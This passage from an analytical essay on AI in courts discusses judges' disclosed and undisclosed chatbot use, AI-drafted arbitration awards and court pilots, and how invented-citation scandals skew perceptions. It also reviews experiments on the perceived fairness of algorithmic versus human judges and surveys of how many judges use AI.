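The leftover sentence shows that the judge pasted in a chatbot's text, but not that the chatbot found the man guilty. "Re-edited" suggests that an earlier version existed, and the judge may have written it himself and used the chatbot only to tidy it. Italian law would probably let him do that. But he had kept no record of how he used the tool, so the appeal judges couldn't rule out that the chatbot had decided the verdict. What may have been a minor lapse therefore became a reason to hold the whole trial again, which is a burden on the victim and witnesses as well as the defendant.

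In January 2023, a Colombian judge in Cartagena ruled that a health insurer had to pay for an autistic child's treatment, and he included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It still called for guidelines on judges' use of AI. The court gave more weight to when the judge used ChatGPT than to the presence of machine-written text in the ruling. It could establish the order of events only because he had disclosed the exchange and his own reasons were enough to support the result.

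Judges who are open about using AI can also be rebuked for it. In February 2026, in an appeal over a Texas election law, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit noted that the trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI as an adjunct in a case of that kind, though she wasn't certain it was the same case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes her warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", a phrase she took from Grassley. Judges who read that passage have a reason to keep quiet about their own AI use, especially if they think their work is sound.

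### Courts and arbitrators that plan for it

The use of AI in Mississippi, New Jersey and Esquel was discovered by accident. Other institutions have announced that they want software to help write decisions.

| System | What the software does | What people do | Can outsiders read the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association | Summarises the dispute and drafts the award | The parties check the summary, and an arbitrator revises and signs the award | Usually not |
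| Los Angeles Superior Court trial | Helps judges draft rulings | The judge decides what to adopt | Yes, but not necessarily which ones AI helped to draft |
| Abu Dhabi, planned | Helps reach decisions at several stages of a case | Observe and verify | None exist yet |

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The association first offered it for construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it. The software sets out each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check whether it has done so correctly. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award for the human arbitrator.

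Courts would do well to copy the parties' check. When software reduces a tenant's forty minutes of testimony to a page, the tenant is more likely than the judge to notice that her most important remark is missing. She can check the page in a few minutes, whereas the judge would have to go through the whole recording. But the check covers only the summary. If the software summarizes both sides accurately and then gives too much weight to a late invoice, the arbitrator has to catch the error. She starts from a finished draft, much like the Nevada referee, so her signature alone doesn't show that she authored the award.

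Two building companies that choose a cheaper process can accept that risk, but the hotel cook can't choose who decides his appeal. The association's system also avoids the hardest part of his case, because a dispute decided on documents rarely depends on whether a witness is lying. Arbitration awards are normally confidential, so outsiders can't compare the drafts with the final awards or see how often arbitrators change the result.

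Litigants in Los Angeles didn't choose their court either. Kralik learned of the court's trial of the software from a *Los Angeles Times* headline in March 2026, which said the programme was helping judges craft rulings. His objection, which compares the software with a research attorney he had trained, is fair if the software drafts the ruling before the judge has given it any instructions. It is weaker if the judge reads the papers, decides the result and then tells the software what to write.

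Since before AI, civil judges in Los Angeles have often posted a tentative ruling before a hearing so that the lawyers can argue against it. If a judge uses the software for these rulings, this safeguard gives the parties a chance to find its mistakes before they do any harm. It works best when both sides have lawyers. A tenant without one may take a fluent tentative ruling as a sign that the matter is closed. To test the software, researchers would need to know which rulings it had helped to write and what the judge had changed, as well as having access to the published rulings.

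Abu Dhabi's plan is the most ambitious of the three. In July 2026 its Judicial Department announced a platform meant to help make judicial decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. The state news agency describes it as the first of its kind in the world, working under full human observation and verification (cited in Erin, 2026, *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ*). The department will introduce it over 18 months, and Erin gives September 2027 as the start.

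Taken literally, the announcement's description of judges observing and verifying makes the software the author and the judge its reviewer, which is contrary to English guidance and the position of Quebec's chief judges. But the announcement is short and promotional, and the department may end up building something closer to a research tool. It would be more useful to know whether judges must record their own view before they see the platform's output, and whether they can depart from that output without explaining themselves to the department that runs the platform.

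### The mistakes that become news

These cases give a distorted picture of how well AI writes rulings, because some errors are much easier to expose than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for an invented case and find nothing. Showing that a ruling gave too little weight to a witness requires knowing the evidence, and even then the error may look like an ordinary human misjudgment.

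Suppose judges issue 10,000 rulings that began as AI drafts. Fifty cite an invented case, another 400 misdescribe important evidence, and the rest are sound. Litigants discover 40 of the invented cases and trace all of them to AI. They also notice 40 of the rulings that misdescribe evidence, but can trace only four to AI. The public hears about the 44 failures traced to AI. Invented cases make up 91 percent of those failures, but only 11 percent of the 450 bad rulings.

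Now suppose that every court copies Wingate's new rule about printouts, and the number of rulings with invented cases drops from 50 to five, of which litigants find four. The total number of bad rulings falls only from 450 to 405, but the public hears about eight failures instead of 44, so courts seem to have nearly solved the problem. As models and citation checks improve, scandals like Mississippi's will probably become rarer, but that will be weak evidence about how often courts make other mistakes.

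The same record can make AI look worse than it is. Newspapers don't report that a judge used a chatbot to draft a sound ruling, and judges have little reason to volunteer it. Nobody can tell from the scandals how many mistakes the same judges and clerks would have made without AI, or, therefore, whether AI drafts are better or worse than human ones. Observers may also blame AI for mistakes that people made. Frohock was reluctant to attribute the errors in Wingate's order to AI before Wingate had explained them, although AI had in fact caused them.

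Whether anyone notices errors in a ruling also depends on the parties. Mississippi's lawyers knew who had sued the state and what its statute said, and they objected within two days. An invented case could easily go unnoticed in an eviction court where the tenant has no lawyer and the landlord's lawyer is pleased with the result.

Even in Mississippi, the public almost lost access to the evidence. Wingate removed the original order from the public docket, saying people might otherwise cite a flawed draft in later cases. The clerk's office kept a copy, but Wingate ruled that the court had no duty to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The appeal judges could read the order because the state had attached its own copy to a later motion, and Smith wrote that they were "lucky" it had. The court could have prevented people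 from citing the draft by marking it as withdrawn and leaving it on the docket.

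## Surveys of the public and of judges

Few litigants learn how much of a ruling was written by software. To find out whether people would mind, researchers usually describe an invented case and ask participants how fair the decision was. Participants tend to rate human judges higher, but fairly small changes to the procedure can shrink or remove the difference.

### John Smith's day in robot court

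Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, had 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses in all three of the study's stories. In one he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens, and in another he fails to get bail on a marijuana charge. In the third he gets the maximum 15 years for manslaughter, after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

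Each participant read one story. The researchers varied at random whether a person or an algorithm decided John's case, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The understandable decisions followed a flowchart that anybody could retrace. The text described the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

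Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The regression results imply these averages:

| John's case | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The type of case affected fairness ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants thought it fairer for an algorithm to give John 15 years than for a human arbitrator to refuse him a refund. They may have distrusted private arbitration, but the stories differ in too many ways to tell. The preference for a human was slightly stronger in the sentencing story, but not significantly so, even though ten extra years in prison were at stake.

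A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 on average and an understandable decision by 0.30. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

A hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance. When both held a hearing, the human was still ahead by about 0.6 points. Software can therefore catch up only by offering something the official doesn't. That is realistic when a claims officer first refuses the hotel cook's claim without talking to him, but not on appeal, where the referee already holds a hearing.

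To find out why people preferred the human, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked what participants thought of each decision-maker. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective account for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak for only 2 percent. If this is right, people prefer human judges largely because they think humans do the job better, and better software could change their minds. But the estimate depends on strong assumptions. Someone who dislikes robot judges on principle may also rate them as less accurate, even after reading that the algorithm is very accurate.

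### A brief look is enough

Most real systems leave a person nominally in charge, so Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested an arrangement in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, this arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the person barely scrutinised the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate.

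The effect was only partial among Black liberals. The abstract of an earlier version, Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reported that Black participants also saw a smaller gap between robot and human courts than White participants did. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which Americans generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did. Perhaps people who have less faith in human judges are less reassured when one is added.

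Other studies suggest that judges do lose trust by using algorithms. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite a 2018 study by Ric Simmons, who found people sceptical of judges who rely on predictive algorithms. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists another study, in which people trusted judges who used only their own expertise more than judges assisted by AI. In a 2018 Pew survey, 56 percent of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people seeking parole. The 2026 experiments are much larger than most such studies, but they don't settle whether using an algorithm makes people trust a judge less.

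### Refusal letters from German agencies

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans three refusal letters from agencies. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne had asked to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, near his sister. A mother had asked for a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate had applied to a master's programme. Each letter either carried an official's signature or said that the decision was fully automated.

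When the letters gave no reasons, participants rated the human decisions 0.58 points fairer than the automated ones on a seven-point scale. When the letters gave a specific reason, such as a lack of places at the centres the mother had chosen, the gap fell to about 0.2 points, and in the asylum and university cases it was no longer statistically significant. An automated refusal with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed refusal without one. On average, telling people what would have changed the result worked about as well as giving a specific reason. The EU's Court of Justice has said that this kind of explanation may be enough.

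But even an empty reason, a sentence saying only that the agency had followed the "applicable regulations", raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. In the university case, signed letters with that sentence were rated about as highly as signed letters with a real explanation. A high fairness rating is therefore weak evidence that an agency has explained its decision properly.

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) had already asked how fair people find algorithmic predictions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They varied how much responsibility the machine had, and Henning and Langenbach cite the study as evidence that more human oversight can make automated decisions seem fairer. None of these experiments covers cash benefits. The daycare letter comes closest, but it is much easier to establish whether a centre has a free place than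 whether the cook quit.

### Aversion, or a wish to be heard?

Researchers often call a preference for human decisions "algorithm aversion". Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that the term has several meanings. In the strict sense, people prefer a human even though an algorithm generally performs better, which looks like a mistake. Some writers also use the term when nobody knows which performs better, or when the human performs better and the preference seems right.

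Sunstein and Gaffe list several reasons people resist algorithms. People like to feel in control, some find it morally wrong for a machine to judge a person, and many believe that experts know things an algorithm can't use. People often don't know why algorithms perform well, and they forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. This may be partly sensible, since software is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

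The strict label fits some bail decisions, where there is evidence that a model can predict misconduct better than judges can. It doesn't clearly fit the cook's appeal. To call him averse, a critic would first need evidence that software is better than a referee at deciding whether he or his manager is telling the truth.

A more sympathetic reading is that people want a hearing and have good reasons to. Earlier research that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia review suggests that people value a chance to speak partly because it might change the result, and also as a sign of respect, even when they have little influence. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute, so they can't reproduce the feeling of having somebody listen. This goes too far as a prediction about feelings, since a hearing before an algorithm also raised ratings. But the people giving those ratings were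 onlookers. A court could also make a litigant feel heard without listening, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn of long hearings that never affect the outcome and soothing explanations that are false.

The cook needs a hearing in which his answer to the manager can change the result. The experiments give the state a good reason to offer hearings and specific explanations whether a human or an algorithm decides, and a weaker reason to require that a human decide.

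### From preferring human judges to requiring them

Public opinion still matters. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so they may be less likely to obey courts that seem unfair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia count this as a reason to keep human judges, though not necessarily a decisive one. But participants in the John Smith study didn't have to obey a ruling, so it didn't test whether they would. A gap of half a point also doesn't mean that most people object to AI judges, because the same gap would appear if half the participants rated the algorithm one point lower and the rest saw no difference.

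Judging a stranger's case is also much easier than living through one's own. Sunstein and Gaffe treat the difference between hypothetical situations and real life as an open question. The John Smith experiments date from 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Experience with chatbots could make people more willing to accept AI judges, or less willing if a chatbot had given them bad advice. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people already preferred automation in some settings, including traffic control and university admissions.

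John's story also leaves out delay and cost. Suppose Nevada let the cook choose between a software ruling within a week and a hearing before a referee in four months. He might think the referee is fairer and still choose the software because his rent is due. The choice would be even easier if he could appeal to the referee after losing.

People seem to weigh the benefits and risks of AI judging when a survey raises them. In June 2025, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans about generative AI settling a landlord-tenant dispute in court without a human judge. On a five-point scale, agreement that the benefits outweighed the risks averaged 3.28, slightly above the midpoint. Respondents worried most about errors, then about the missing human element. The benefits they mentioned most were saving time, then saving money. Some also expected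 relief at not having to face a judge, which fits Huq's point that human attention can be humiliating. People who thought the German courts were fair were no more hostile to the idea than people who didn't, and regular users of generative AI were not significantly keener on it.

Many participants in the 2026 experiments were content for the human decision-maker to do very little work, which is a further problem for anyone who argues from public preference. If people's sense of fairness determined who should decide, it would presumably also determine how much work that person had to do. An advocate who relies on these surveys to keep human judges would then have trouble objecting to officials who just click to approve.

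The surveys don't show whether the public cares that a decision-maker is licensed or only that they are human, because none of the experiments compares licensed professionals with other people. John's human judge is "very experienced", and the German official appears only as a signature. The closest evidence is a comment from one of Kieslich's respondents, who wanted lawyers "sitting in the background" while AI handled disputes. An inexpensive experiment could test whether licensing matters by attributing the same ruling to a judge with a law degree, a magistrate with four days' training, a benefits officer and an algorithm.

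### How many judges use AI

The best recent figures on judges come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey in late 2025 to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 federal judges, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 61.6 percent of the respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 5.4 percent used one daily, 17 percent weekly and 19.6 percent monthly.

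The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. About 69 of the 112 judges who replied said they used AI. If none of the 390 who didn't reply used it, the true share among the 502 would be 14 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but it's hard to tell whether the survey overstates or understates AI use. Judges with no interest in AI may have ignored the survey, and so may judges who would rather not discuss their use of it. Only six appellate judges answered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, which is too few to draw conclusions about the appeal courts.

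Judges and their staff mostly use the tools for legal research, though PYMNTS also mentions document review and drafting. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that they are more likely to use specialist legal products than general chatbots. The 61.6 percent includes both a judge who once looked up a precedent and a judge who has software draft every ruling, so it can't show how often software writes the reasons for a ruling.

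Judges differ widely on whether their staff may use AI. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three judges permits or encourages it, 20 percent formally prohibit it and nearly 18 percent discourage it. Judges who ban AI may still not know whether their clerks use it. Loza de Siles (2025), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence upon the Judiciary*, found that American courts don't fully know how far judges and staff are exposed to AI, so surveys of judges may miss some use.

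Surveys of judges can get high response rates. The UK's Judicial Attitude Survey reached 94 percent of salaried judges and found them open to help from language models but cautious about it, according to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*.

Worldwide figures are older and rougher. In a 2023 survey by UNESCO (2024), the UN's education, science and culture agency, 44 percent of respondents used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The survey drew just over 500 responses from 96 countries, or about five per country, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. Respondents included prosecutors as well as judges. UNDP's *Asia-Pacific Risks Widening Justice Gaps Without Action* adds that 73 percent wanted mandatory regulation. Many more judges have probably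 tried AI since 2023, but these figures don't measure whether training has kept up.
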